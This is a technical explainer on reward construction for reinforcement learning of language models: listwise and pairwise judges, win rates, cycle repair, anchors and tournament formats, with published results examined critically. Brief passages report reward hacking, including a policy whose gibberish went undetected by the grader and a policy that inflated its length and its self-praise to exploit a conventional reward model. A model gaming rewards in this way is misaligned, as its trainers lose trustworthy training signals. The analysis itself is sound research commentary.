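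$$r^{\text{HRR}}_i \;=\; c_i + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i} - 1\right)$$

With τ = 0.1, the bonus never exceeds a tenth of a point, so a wrong answer can't overtake a right one. But in a group where every answer is right, the bonus is the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it as large as any other. Without a further rule, GRPO would strongly discourage some correct answers. RLRR therefore clips the advantages, so that a correct answer never gets less than −0.001 and an incorrect one never more than +0.001. For eight correct answers with distinct ranks, the formulas give:

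| Rank | HRR reward | Advantage | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1000 | +1.12 | +1.12 |
| 2 | 1.0995 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| 3 | 1.0931 | +0.93 | +0.93 |
| 4 | 1.0762 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 5 | 1.0537 | −0.13 | −0.001 |
| 6 | 1.0322 | −0.71 | −0.001 |
| 7 | 1.0142 | −1.20 | −0.001 |
| 8 | 1.0000 | −1.58 | −0.001 |

Niu and colleagues chose the tanh function to give top-ranked responses a significant boost. In a group of eight, however, it gives first and second place nearly the same score, and the largest gap is between fourth and fifth.

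They trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on about 16,000 maths and logic problems, with extra maths data for the larger one, and compared RLRR with GRPO and three of its variants, including DAPO. The figures are average accuracy in per cent over eight maths benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles:

| Method | Maths, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
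| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR with HRR | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| RLRR with PRR | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

HRR scored higher than every baseline on all four averages, but PRR scored slightly lower than DAPO on the larger model. Even the "pure" reward uses the answer key here, because the re-sorting puts correct answers first.

These gains may not come from reading responses side by side. In one ablation, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above incorrect ones but ordered the answers within each category at random. On four maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3%, the random order 37.5% and the full method 38.0%, so the random order produced 1.2 points of the full method's 1.7-point gain. The full method also favours shorter solutions. A separate ablation without that preference averaged 37.7% on the same benchmarks, only 0.2 points above the random order.

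Random ranks probably help because of the clipping. In an all-correct group, clipping removes nearly all of the negative advantages and leaves the positive ones, so it pushes the policy towards some of its correct answers, where plain GRPO would give no push. In an all-wrong group, clipping leaves only the negative advantages. If so, much of the benefit comes from using the absolute correctness of the answers, which GRPO normally discards when a group is all correct or all wrong.

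Another experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, supports the same conclusion. GRPO averaged 31.3% over seven maths benchmarks. RLRR averaged 31.9% when its ranks came from a conventional reward model's separate scores, and 32.1% when they came from the Ranking Reward Model.

The evidence from writing is more favourable. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended writing and tested it on WritingBench, where another model grades the results:

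| Source of the reward | Raw scores | Scores turned into ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, a conventional reward model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | – | 81.33 |

Turning the same scores into ranks improved results by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The Ranking Reward Model did 6.6 points better than the best of those runs. This large gap may well come partly from seeing the responses together. But the team also trained this ranker on its own rankings of responses from models of different sizes, so the ranker differed from the other two in data as well as format.

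Corbitt told Latent Space that a dedicated general-purpose judge is unlikely to do better than the frontier laboratories' models, because the laboratories surely train them on judging tasks already. He made an exception for unusual tasks with plenty of data on what counts as good, which is closer to what the Ranking Reward Model was built for.

### How many rollouts one judge can compare

OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight rollouts and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge. Yet it also advises increasing the group size if rankings are inconsistent. Both can be right. A larger group makes the group mean steadier, so a rollout's advantage depends less on which siblings it happened to have, but it also gives the judge more rollouts to tell apart. Going from four rollouts to eight may therefore help, while going from eight to 32 may make the rankings worse.

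Developers could find out which problem they have by giving the judge the same group several times in different orders. If the scores change a lot, the judge is the cause, and a more capable judge or more specific criteria, which OpenPipe also suggests, make more sense than extra rollouts. Corbitt said at the launch that RULER did nothing about order effects, but he proposed checking for them by averaging the scores at each position.

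The limit also depends on how long the rollouts are. Eight jokes fit on a page, but eight rollouts like the one Scale published would contain 112 tool calls with their outputs, and removing the shared opening saves little once the rollouts diverge. Every added rollout makes the call longer and more expensive, and gives the judge more text that could influence how it scores the others. A failed call also affects the whole group, rather than one rollout as in pointwise scoring. RULER's recommended production setting drops the group when this happens.

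The Ranking Reward Model has a stricter limit, since it always sorts four responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so a classifier with one output per order would quickly become impractical. For a group of eight, RLRR splits the responses into two sets of four, ranks each set, and merges the results using correctness and length. A writing task has no answer key to help with the merging. If one set contains the four best essays, its second-best essay gets a local rank of 2 while the best essay of the weaker set gets a 1, and the ranker never compares the two. When Niu and colleagues used the ranker to pick the best answer from eight or 16, they held a second round between the winners, but that doesn't produce the complete order that training needs.

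The case for ranking is also weaker with larger groups when a program can check the answers, because a group of 16 is less likely to be all correct or all wrong. With 16 responses per problem, GRPO and RLRR both averaged 55.4% on maths. With eight, RLRR led by 1.0 point (55.3% against 54.3%), and with four it led by 0.4. If this lead came only from getting a training signal out of all-correct or all-wrong groups, it should have been largest with four responses, where such groups are most common, but differences this small may be noise.

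## The case for comparing rollouts two at a time

A judge that compares rollouts in pairs reads only two at a time, however large the group is. The trainer works out the order of the whole group from many pairwise verdicts, which avoids having to rank sets of four and merge the results. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba project on training models to write, says that a judge that always reads exactly two responses is easier to train and more accurate, because extra responses can distract it.

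Annotators mostly choose between two answers, so a pairwise judge that learned from them also does the same task during training. If one verdict looks doubtful, the trainer can repeat that comparison, or rerun it with the two rollouts in the opposite order, without judging the rest of the group again.

### From verdicts to win rates

Suppose the policy produces four Lisbon plans, A to D, and the judge compares all six possible pairs. The trainer passes each plan's win rate to GRPO as its reward:

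| Plan | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Win rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | win | win | win | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | loss | – | win | win | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | loss | loss | – | win | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | loss | loss | loss | – | 0 | −1.34 |

When the verdicts are consistent, as they are here, the win rates are always evenly spaced. They match what the Pure Relative Reward would give for these ranks, so they also don't show how far apart the plans are.

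### When the verdicts form a cycle

Suppose one verdict changes, so that C beats A. Even a careful judge could produce this result. A might beat B on price and B might beat C on flights, but when the judge compares A and C, the better hotel in C might stand out. A, B and C now have two wins each and a win rate of 0.67, and D still has none. The advantages become +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. The policy learns to avoid D but learns nothing about how to choose among the other three.

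The Kemeny rule, a method from voting theory, resolves such a cycle by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. With one verdict per pair, it can't choose a single order here because three are tied. The order A, B, C, D contradicts only the verdict that C beats A, and the orders B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D also contradict one verdict each.

Repeating each comparison can break the tie. Suppose the judge compares every pair eight times and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3, while D loses every vote. The rule now counts contradicted votes:

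| Order | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |
| C, A, B, D | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 |

Each of the other 21 orders contradicts at least 12 votes, so the rule picks the order A, B, C, D. If each plan's reward is the number of plans ranked below it, the advantages are the same as in the first table.

Trying every order quickly becomes slow as the group grows, so trainers can instead accept the most lopsided verdicts first and discard any later verdict that would complete a cycle. In the example, they accept that D is last, then that A beats B and B beats C, and discard the 5–3 vote for C over A. This shortcut doesn't always find the Kemeny order, but it does here.

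The repair treats a cycle as a mistake. If the three plans are about equally good in different ways, the equal win rates were more accurate than the repaired order, which discourages C because of a few votes.

### The judge's confidence as a reward

Another way to get a numeric score from a pairwise judge takes less compute. When the judge writes "A" or "B" as its verdict, it assigns a probability to each letter. The trainer can therefore compare each rollout with a single reference response and use the probability of the rollout's letter as the rollout's reward.

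In *RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found two faults in this method. The first is that judges now usually reason before they give a verdict. By the time the judge writes the letter, it has already decided, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. The team measured this on a related judge that labels one response at a time, and found that 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. A rollout that is slightly better than the reference and one that is far better would both get nearly 1.

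The other fault is that the probability measures how sure the judge is that a rollout is better, not how much better it is. A judge may be almost certain that a Lisbon plan beats an otherwise identical one costing five euros more.

To see how much this matters, the team trained a conventional reward model and a generative judge, which writes out its verdict, on the same preference data, starting both from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative judge picked the better of two responses much more accurately. But the policy trained with the judge's probabilities as its reward scored only 31.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the conventional model. Removing the judge's reasoning should make its probabilities less extreme, but doing so raised the score only to 32.4%.

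### Rewarding wins

Wang and colleagues keep the verdicts and ignore the probabilities. They tested two versions:

- In *self-competitive ranking*, the judge compares every pair of rollouts in the group, and each rollout earns 0.1 per win.
- In *anchor-guided ranking*, a reference policy that doesn't change during training writes a few anchors for each prompt, and each rollout earns 0.1 per anchor it beats.

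Either version can use majority voting, in which the judge makes each comparison eight times and the more frequent verdict counts. When the rollouts compete with each other, the method with voting also uses the shortcut described above to repair cycles.

The value of 0.1 per win would make no difference if wins were the only reward, because GRPO would divide it out. But when the policy reasoned before answering, the team also gave 1 point for correct formatting. At that value, even a rollout that wins every comparison can't make up for a missing format point. Results got worse when the team raised the value above 1, probably because winning answers in the wrong format could then score higher than correctly formatted ones.

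In the main experiment, the policy and the judge were both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The judge learned from 40,500 human preferences with written reasons. The policy trained on 7,500 prompts with groups of eight and, in the anchor version, eight anchors per prompt. The table gives scores in per cent for a policy that reasons before it answers:

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
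|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins against siblings | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Same, with eight votes and cycle repair | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Same, with eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

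AlpacaEval2 also uses a language model to compare answers in pairs. For each of its 805 prompts, the evaluator, GPT-5 in the final assessment, compares the policy's answer with one by an older GPT-4 model. The score is the policy's win rate, corrected for length. A policy trained to win comparisons judged by one language model may have learned things that also raise its win rate with another, whether or not they make the answers better.

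The other benchmarks make this a less likely explanation for the whole gain. WildBench scores answers one at a time, and the gain there was larger, from 48.3 to 58.1 with anchors. MATH-500 has an answer key, and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 47.8%. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, rewarding wins mostly prevented a decline. The anchor-trained policy only matched its score from before reinforcement learning, but the older kinds of reward had lowered that score by three or four points.

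Comparing each rollout with several opponents takes more judge calls than comparing it with one, and the extra calls might have produced the gain. To test this, the team gave the probability method the same number of calls, using the 3-billion-parameter judge. It reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for wins against siblings and 35.8% for wins against anchors, so the extra calls alone don't explain the gain. But the probability method apparently used its calls to repeat the same comparison, while the other two compared each rollout with seven or eight different opponents. The variety of opponents may matter as much as the switch from probabilities to wins.

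The benefits of voting and cycle repair are less clear. With the larger judge, removing cycle repair lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 1.9 points. But adding voting and repair together gained only 1.3 points in the main experiment, so effects of this size may be noise. For a policy that answered without reasoning first, voting on the anchor comparisons lowered the AlpacaEval2 score from 35.2% to 34.8%.

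Eight or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, but with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many responses from one model contain little variety and add few informative comparisons. That would explain why the results stopped improving, but not why some fell.

### Siblings or a fixed yardstick

Researchers who favour pairwise comparison disagree about what the judge should compare each rollout with. Wang and colleagues prefer fixed anchors, because siblings improve along with the policy. A Lisbon plan that beats half of its siblings early in training might beat almost none later, so the same plan would earn a lower reward. Against fixed anchors, its reward stays the same, apart from noise in the judge's verdicts. A rising average score against anchors also shows that the policy has improved on that request, which win rates among siblings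 cannot show because they always average one half.

Anchors can also preserve some of the gaps between rollouts. With eight anchors of varying quality, one plan might beat seven, the next six and a third only one, and GRPO would then discourage the third much more strongly than the second. Wang and colleagues say that rewards should reflect how much better one response is than another and argue that both of their versions achieve this, but a consistent order among eight siblings always gives 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whatever the gaps between them.

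The team compared the two versions without voting on five benchmarks, including a harder chat benchmark, ArenaHardV2, under six combinations of policy, judge and reasoning. Anchors did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons, including all six on MATH-500, but on AlpacaEval2 each version won three. Most differences were below two points. At these settings, anchors needed 64 judge calls per group, while the other version needed 28.

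Jia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They first considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference for the next, but the policy soon surpassed it. If the policy beats the reference 95% of the time, all eight rollouts will beat it in 66% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. A reference that is far too good causes the same problem, since every rollout loses to it.

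*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a training run at Shopee, the online retailer, that compares each rollout with a single reference answer where one exists. The rollout gets 1 if the judge considers it at least as good as the reference and 0 if not. Once the policy reliably matches the reference, this reward no longer trains it to improve.

### A sibling as a temporary anchor

The method in *Writing-Zero*, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one rollout from the group at random and compares the others with it. The judge writes criteria for the request, criticises both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A rollout that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. If the judge votes more than once, the rollout must win every vote. BRPO uses these advantages without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

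With the four Lisbon plans and the original, consistent verdicts, the advantages depend on which plan becomes the reference:

| Reference | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| Average | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

The averages equal twice the win rate minus one. BRPO therefore roughly estimates the full tournament's result from a fraction of the comparisons. The estimate is right on average, but in any one group plan B may get +1 or −1 depending on the draw. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar method that compares each rollout with a random "pivot" in both orders and gives the pivot the average of its own scores.

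If the reference is the best or worst in the group, nearly all the other rollouts get the same advantage. BRPO therefore drops a group when the verdicts are too one-sided, which for 16 rollouts means at least 13 get the same number. Even if the judge ranked 16 rollouts with perfect consistency, BRPO would drop about 40% of groups because the randomly chosen reference was too close to the top or bottom.

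Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with ordinary GRPO and a conventional reward model, starting from the untuned Qwen3-32B-Base. On their own test of 211 writing requests, the base model scored 1.23, the GRPO version 2.83 and the BRPO version 3.84. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences for those requests, graded the responses. When they started from a model already fine-tuned for writing, BRPO's lead was much smaller, 3.93 against 3.69.

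On the public WritingBench, the conventional reward produced the higher score both times, 8.87 to 8.29 and 8.77 to 8.68. The team dismissed the 8.87 because that policy had begun to write gibberish, which the benchmark's grader apparently did not detect. People who compared the two fine-tuned models on 166 requests called 120 a draw, preferring the BRPO version 28 times and the other 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

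Surprisingly, the pairwise judge produced the better writer on the team's own test, even though it was less accurate than the conventional reward model. On two tests of whether a judge picks the writing that people preferred, the pairwise judge was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, not far above guessing. The conventional model, trained on about 200,000 pairs rather than about 10,000, was right 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. The pairwise judge may have produced the better writer partly because it was harder to exploit. When training started from the base model, the policy trained with the conventional reward wrote answers 45% longer and spent seven times as much text explaining how well it had met the request.

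None of this isolates the effect of comparing responses in pairs, because the two methods also differ in the judge's training data and in how they compute the advantage. A run with the pairwise judge, full win rates and GRPO would have separated these effects.

### Letting the policy judge itself

The largest known use of pairwise self-judgement is in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 wrote several responses to each prompt, then ranked them itself by comparing them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics described the general qualities Moonshot wanted, some were meant to prevent known ways of gaming the reward, and annotators wrote others for particular kinds of prompt. The optimiser subtracted the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but did not divide by the standard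 deviation.

A model that grades its own work could drift towards rewarding its own habits. Moonshot first used preference data to teach K2 to judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept training the judge on rollouts from tasks that a program can check, such as maths and code, hoping this would also make the judge more reliable on essays. K2's benchmark results reflect its whole training, so we can't tell from them how much the self-judgement contributed.

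*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) evaluates such a judge over the course of training. The policy is a coding agent that compares pairs of its own rollouts after both have passed all the tests. It is instructed to prefer the one that worked more efficiently, had good grounds for its actions and would be safer to reinforce. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing between two equally common verdicts gives about 0.5. Agreement fell somewhat toward the end of training, but the agent continued to improve on its tasks.

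### Pairs that return scores

A judge comparing two rollouts can score each one in detail as well as pick a winner. In *Focal Reward* (2026), the judge reads two rollouts together and scores both on every item of a rubric. It marks fixed rules, such as format constraints, as kept or broken, and rates qualities like coherence from 0 to 10. The judge scores each pair in both orders, and the trainer averages the results. This lets the judge compare the rollouts, while the reward still shows which criteria each one met and by how much.

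NVIDIA's models also use scores, and the company's reports over ten months describe three ways of choosing which rollouts to compare. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), 16 rollouts form a ring and the judge compares each with its two neighbours, which avoids most of the judge calls needed to compare every pair. The judge rates both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and also ranks them on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A rollout's reward is its average score over its two comparisons, before adjustments for length.

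When the two helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. The first response gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. If both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their rewards are 5.5 and 2.5. That gap of 3 is larger than the gap of 2 between responses that the judge scored 5 and 3, so a larger gap in reward doesn't always mean a larger gap in the judge's scores.

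*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaces the ring with comparisons between all pairs to get a better training signal. The newest report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, doesn't compare sibling rollouts when training the model that teaches the final one to chat. Instead, the judge compares every rollout with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open model, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on several criteria.

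This design avoids some of the trouble Jia and colleagues had with fixed references. A strong outside model's outputs are harder to surpass than the policy's own earlier ones. Because the judge gives scores, two rollouts that both lose to the anchor can still earn different rewards. But NVIDIA also retrained the judge and added new preference data, so we can't tell from the model's results whether the anchor itself was an improvement.

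## How many comparisons a group needs and what they cost

The ways of choosing which rollouts to compare differ greatly in cost. Suppose a group has eight rollouts of 20,000 tokens each, which an agent that searches for flights, hotels and opening hours can easily produce. The table counts only the rollouts that the judge reads, and ignores the opening that they share:

| Method | Judge calls, N = 8 | Input tokens, N = 8 | Judge calls, any N | Input tokens, N = 16 |
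|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 160,000 | N | 320,000 |
| Listwise | 1 | 160,000 | 1 | 320,000 |
| One rollout as anchor | 7 | 280,000 | N − 1 | 600,000 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 560,000 | 2N − 2 | 1,200,000 |
| All pairs | 28 | 1,120,000 | N(N − 1)/2 | 4,800,000 |

A pairwise call contains two rollouts, or 40,000 tokens. The seeded knockout first makes seven calls to compare one rollout with each of the others, which gives a provisional order. The knockout itself takes seven more calls, since every match eliminates one rollout. Each pair can be judged in both orders so that neither rollout gains from being shown first, but this doubles the figures in the last three rows. Comparing all pairs then takes 56 calls and 2.24 million tokens.

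When the judge compares all pairs in a group of N rollouts, it reads each rollout N − 1 times. In a seeded knockout it reads each one fewer than four times on average, so the gap widens as the group grows. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used win rates over all pairs as rewards and reports that this took much more computation than pointwise scoring. Song and colleagues say the computation for a knockout grows roughly with N log N, but a single bracket needs only N − 1 matches.

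Each anchor from outside the group takes N calls, so n anchors take N × n. For a group of eight rollouts, eight anchors, as in RRC's main experiment, take 64 calls, more than twice the 28 needed to compare all pairs. Outside anchors save calls for a group of this size only when there are three or fewer, because three take 24 calls and four take 32.

### What the count leaves out

Pointwise and listwise scoring have the same token count, but a listwise judge has to read all 160,000 tokens at once. A model with a 128,000-token context window can't do that, though it could easily fit a pair. Longer calls also take more computation per token, because standard attention relates each token to all the earlier ones. One call of 160,000 tokens takes eight times as much attention computation as eight calls of 20,000. Comparing all 28 pairs takes 14 times as much as those eight calls, which is less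 than twice as much as the listwise call, even though the pairwise calls read seven times as many tokens.

Latency depends on which calls can run at the same time. With enough hardware, all 28 pairwise calls for eight rollouts can start together. A knockout among the same eight needs four stages in sequence (the seeding, then three rounds), because the matches in each round depend on the results of the stage before.

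The computation needed per token depends on the judge's size. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used a judge with 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for any one token, which keeps the computation low. The judge ran on one extra GPU. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for standard GRPO. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, but it is a 66% increase in GPU-hours. Judging every step of a rollout separately also takes a lot of computation. *PAIR* (2026) estimates about 107 GPU-hours for some 770,000 judgements over 500 training steps, or half a second each.

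Whether the computation spent on judging matters depends on how much the rollouts require. As a rough rule, training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it. Generating a group of 160,000 tokens and training on it therefore takes about as much computation as reading 640,000 tokens with a model of the policy's size. If the judge is equally large, pointwise scoring adds 25% to that, a seeded knockout 88% and all pairs 175%. With a judge four times as large, the figures are 100%, 350% and 700%. In practice judging adds proportionally less than this, because GPUs generate text much less efficiently than they read it, and an agent also spends time waiting for its tools.

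### Judging rollouts as they finish

Many training systems are asynchronous, so the policy keeps generating new rollouts while the trainer updates it on finished ones. If a group's last rollout arrives late and then needs seven comparisons, the whole group has to wait, and the policy will have changed by the time it is trained on that group.

To avoid this delay, *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each rollout, as soon as it is finished, with the current best, worst and median of those that arrived earlier. The first few arrivals have fewer opponents, so a group of eight needs about 18 comparisons. The judge sees each pair in only one order, chosen at random. This turns any preference for a position into random noise without adding judgements, whereas judging both orders would remove the preference within each pair but double the number of judgements.

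Win rates would be unfair here, because a rollout that faces strong opponents loses more often. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the verdicts to fit a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each rollout's strength while accounting for its opponents, so beating the current best counts for more than beating the current worst. They rescale the strengths so that the best rollout gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

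One method uses the judge only for maths and coding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, which many trainers discard and replace with new ones. Learning from these groups instead made training 27% to 41% faster and saved nearly half the computation used to generate rollouts. Scores on competition maths and coding rose by 7.6% on average compared with training on the answer check alone. Extra judge calls can therefore reduce total computation if they let the trainer learn from rollouts it would otherwise discard.

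### ArenaRL and scores that bunch together

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from Alibaba on agents that plan trips and write research reports, has the most detailed comparison of tournament formats. It first argues that pointwise scoring has trouble separating rollouts as the policy improves, because they become more alike and the judge might give all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. The scores are also noisy. When the team had the judge score one group several times, each rollout's score varied between repeats about as much as the scores differed between rollouts.

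The paper calls this *discriminative collapse*. Suppose eight Lisbon plans differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the judge's error has the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the scores is then noise. If one plan is truly better than another by 0.03, the judge will still score the better plan lower about a quarter of the time. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it enlarges this noise along with the real differences.

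The published illustration covers a single query, so we don't know how often the problem is this severe. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives some independent support. When one language-model judge scored the group, half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties, compared with only 2.7% when the same judge ranked the group. But its scores clustered at opposite ends of the scale, at 0 and 9, rather than in a narrow band.

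### Two readings of every pair

ArenaRL's judge reads the user's request and two complete rollouts, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer. For travel planning, it rates the path to the answer on breadth, relevance and detail, and the answer itself on relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10. The path counts for 60% of a rollout's combined score and the answer for 40%.

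The judge then scores the pair again in the opposite order, and ArenaRL adds each rollout's two scores. Suppose plan A gets 7.4 and plan B 7.0 when A comes first, but A gets 6.8 and B 7.6 when B comes first. The totals are 14.2 for A and 14.6 for B, so B wins. If the judge had scored the pair only once, the plan shown first would have won.

### Five tournament formats

Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of turning such comparisons into a ranking:

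- **All pairs.** Every rollout meets every other, and the win rates give the order. The team treats this as the gold standard.
- **One anchor.** The policy writes one rollout by always choosing its most probable next token, and samples the others at random. The judge compares each of the others with this anchor, and their scores give the order. The anchor's own score is its average over all its comparisons.
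- **Seeded knockout.** The anchor comparisons give each rollout a seed from 1 to N. In the knockout that follows, seed 1 meets seed 8, seed 2 meets seed 7, and so on, and the winners advance.
- **Double elimination.** A rollout goes out after two defeats instead of one. The starting draw is random, which keeps the cost close to that of the seeded knockout.
- **Swiss system.** Nobody goes out. In each round, rollouts with the same record meet, and the number of wins decides the order. If two rollouts have the same number of wins, the one whose opponents won more ranks higher.

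The anchor format takes the least compute but never compares two sampled rollouts directly. If the judge gives one plan 7.5 beside the anchor and another plan 7.3 in a separate call, their order again depends on scores given in isolation from each other.

In a random draw, the two best plans in a group of eight have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round, and the loser then ranks fifth at best, even if the judge is perfect. They have only a four-in-seven chance of meeting in the final. Correct seeds place them in opposite halves of the bracket, so they can't meet before the final.

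A knockout doesn't give a complete order by itself. With eight plans, it identifies a winner and a runner-up, two losing semi-finalists and four first-round losers. ArenaRL sorts the plans that went out in the same round by the scores they collected along the way, and then turns the ranking into rewards:

$$r_i \;=\; 1 - \frac{\text{Rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The best rollout has rank 0 and gets a reward of 1, and the worst gets a reward of 0, as with the Pure Relative Reward. For a group of eight, the advantages again run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps.

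### Does the knockout match a full round of comparisons?

To compare the formats, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of them in groups of eight. The test was Open-Travel, a set of 250 Chinese travel requests that the team built. It covers routes with several stops, searches for nearby places, comparisons of transport, day trips and longer trips. Two judge models compared each plan with a reference plan by a strong commercial model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained agent won, leaving out ties:

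| Format | Comparisons per group of 8 | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as accurate as comparing all pairs, with a fraction of the comparisons. The results are compatible with that but aren't precise enough to rank the formats reliably. With 250 requests, a win rate near 32% has a standard error of about three points, so the gaps between the last three rows could easily be chance. The knockout beat all pairs on day trips and on searches for nearby places, which the team attributes to the seeds filtering out noise. There were only 50 requests of each kind, so luck is an equally good explanation. The team also didn't try double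 elimination with seeds, which would have separated the effect of the seeds from that of the format.

*Tournament-GRPO* ran a similar test with research reports. It also used groups of eight, but with random draws, and it repeated the knockout several times. Each rollout earned a point for every match it won. Three knockouts take 21 comparisons, seven fewer than all pairs. Eight take 56, so that version saves nothing. The table shows the overall score on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, at two points in training:

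| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Pointwise, scores by rubric | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 47.0 | 53.8 |

All these runs used the same judge and the same number of rollouts, so the comparison is fairly clean. Relative rewards usually did better than the two pointwise ones, although GDPO, which also starts from separate rubric scores, reached 50.7 by the end, slightly more than comparing all pairs. The number of knockouts had no consistent effect. Three knockouts did best after 600 steps and worst after 1,100. If adding one more knockout can change a result by six or seven points in either direction, the 0.4-point gap between ArenaRL's two best formats is very weak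 evidence that one is better than the other.

*SEAL* (2026), which ranks language models on benchmarks that have become too easy, provides evidence that seeding improves a ranking. A listwise judge that uses little compute first sorts the models' outputs into rough tiers, and the outputs then compete in a knockout. On four benchmarks, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 1.00 with the ranking from comparing all pairs, versus 0.57 to 0.93 for an unseeded bracket. Pointwise scoring was hardly worse than the seeded knockout, at 0.81 to 0.95, though whole models may be easier to tell apart than rollouts of the same model.

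### ArenaRL against GRPO

For the main travel experiments, the team increased the group to 16 rollouts, which raised ArenaRL's win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%. With groups of two, which need no tournament, the win rate was 20.8%. For 16 rollouts, a seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 120. The paper doesn't test all pairs at that size, so it shows that the two formats perform almost equally only for groups of eight.

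GRPO with pointwise scores ended at 16.4% on Open-Travel, exactly where the model had started. On Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO 25.2%. Several features of the experiment make these gaps hard to interpret:

- **What the judge saw.** The judge for GRPO used the same model and rubric as ArenaRL's, but it read only the final answer. ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and the tool calls, and so did the judges in the final evaluation.
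- **How the test worked.** The evaluation also consisted of pairwise comparisons, and one of the two evaluating models, Qwen3-Max, had been the judge during ArenaRL's training. Human evaluators agreed with the models' verdicts 73.9% of the time.
- **Which outputs counted.** Research win rates include only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer. ArenaRL did so on 99% of tasks and GRPO on 17%, mostly because its rollouts outgrew the model's context window.

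GRPO's 25.2% was therefore calculated from 17 reports. Counting every missing report as a loss would reduce it to about 4%, while ArenaRL's figure would barely change. The gap would then be larger, but much of it would come from ArenaRL finishing the task more often.

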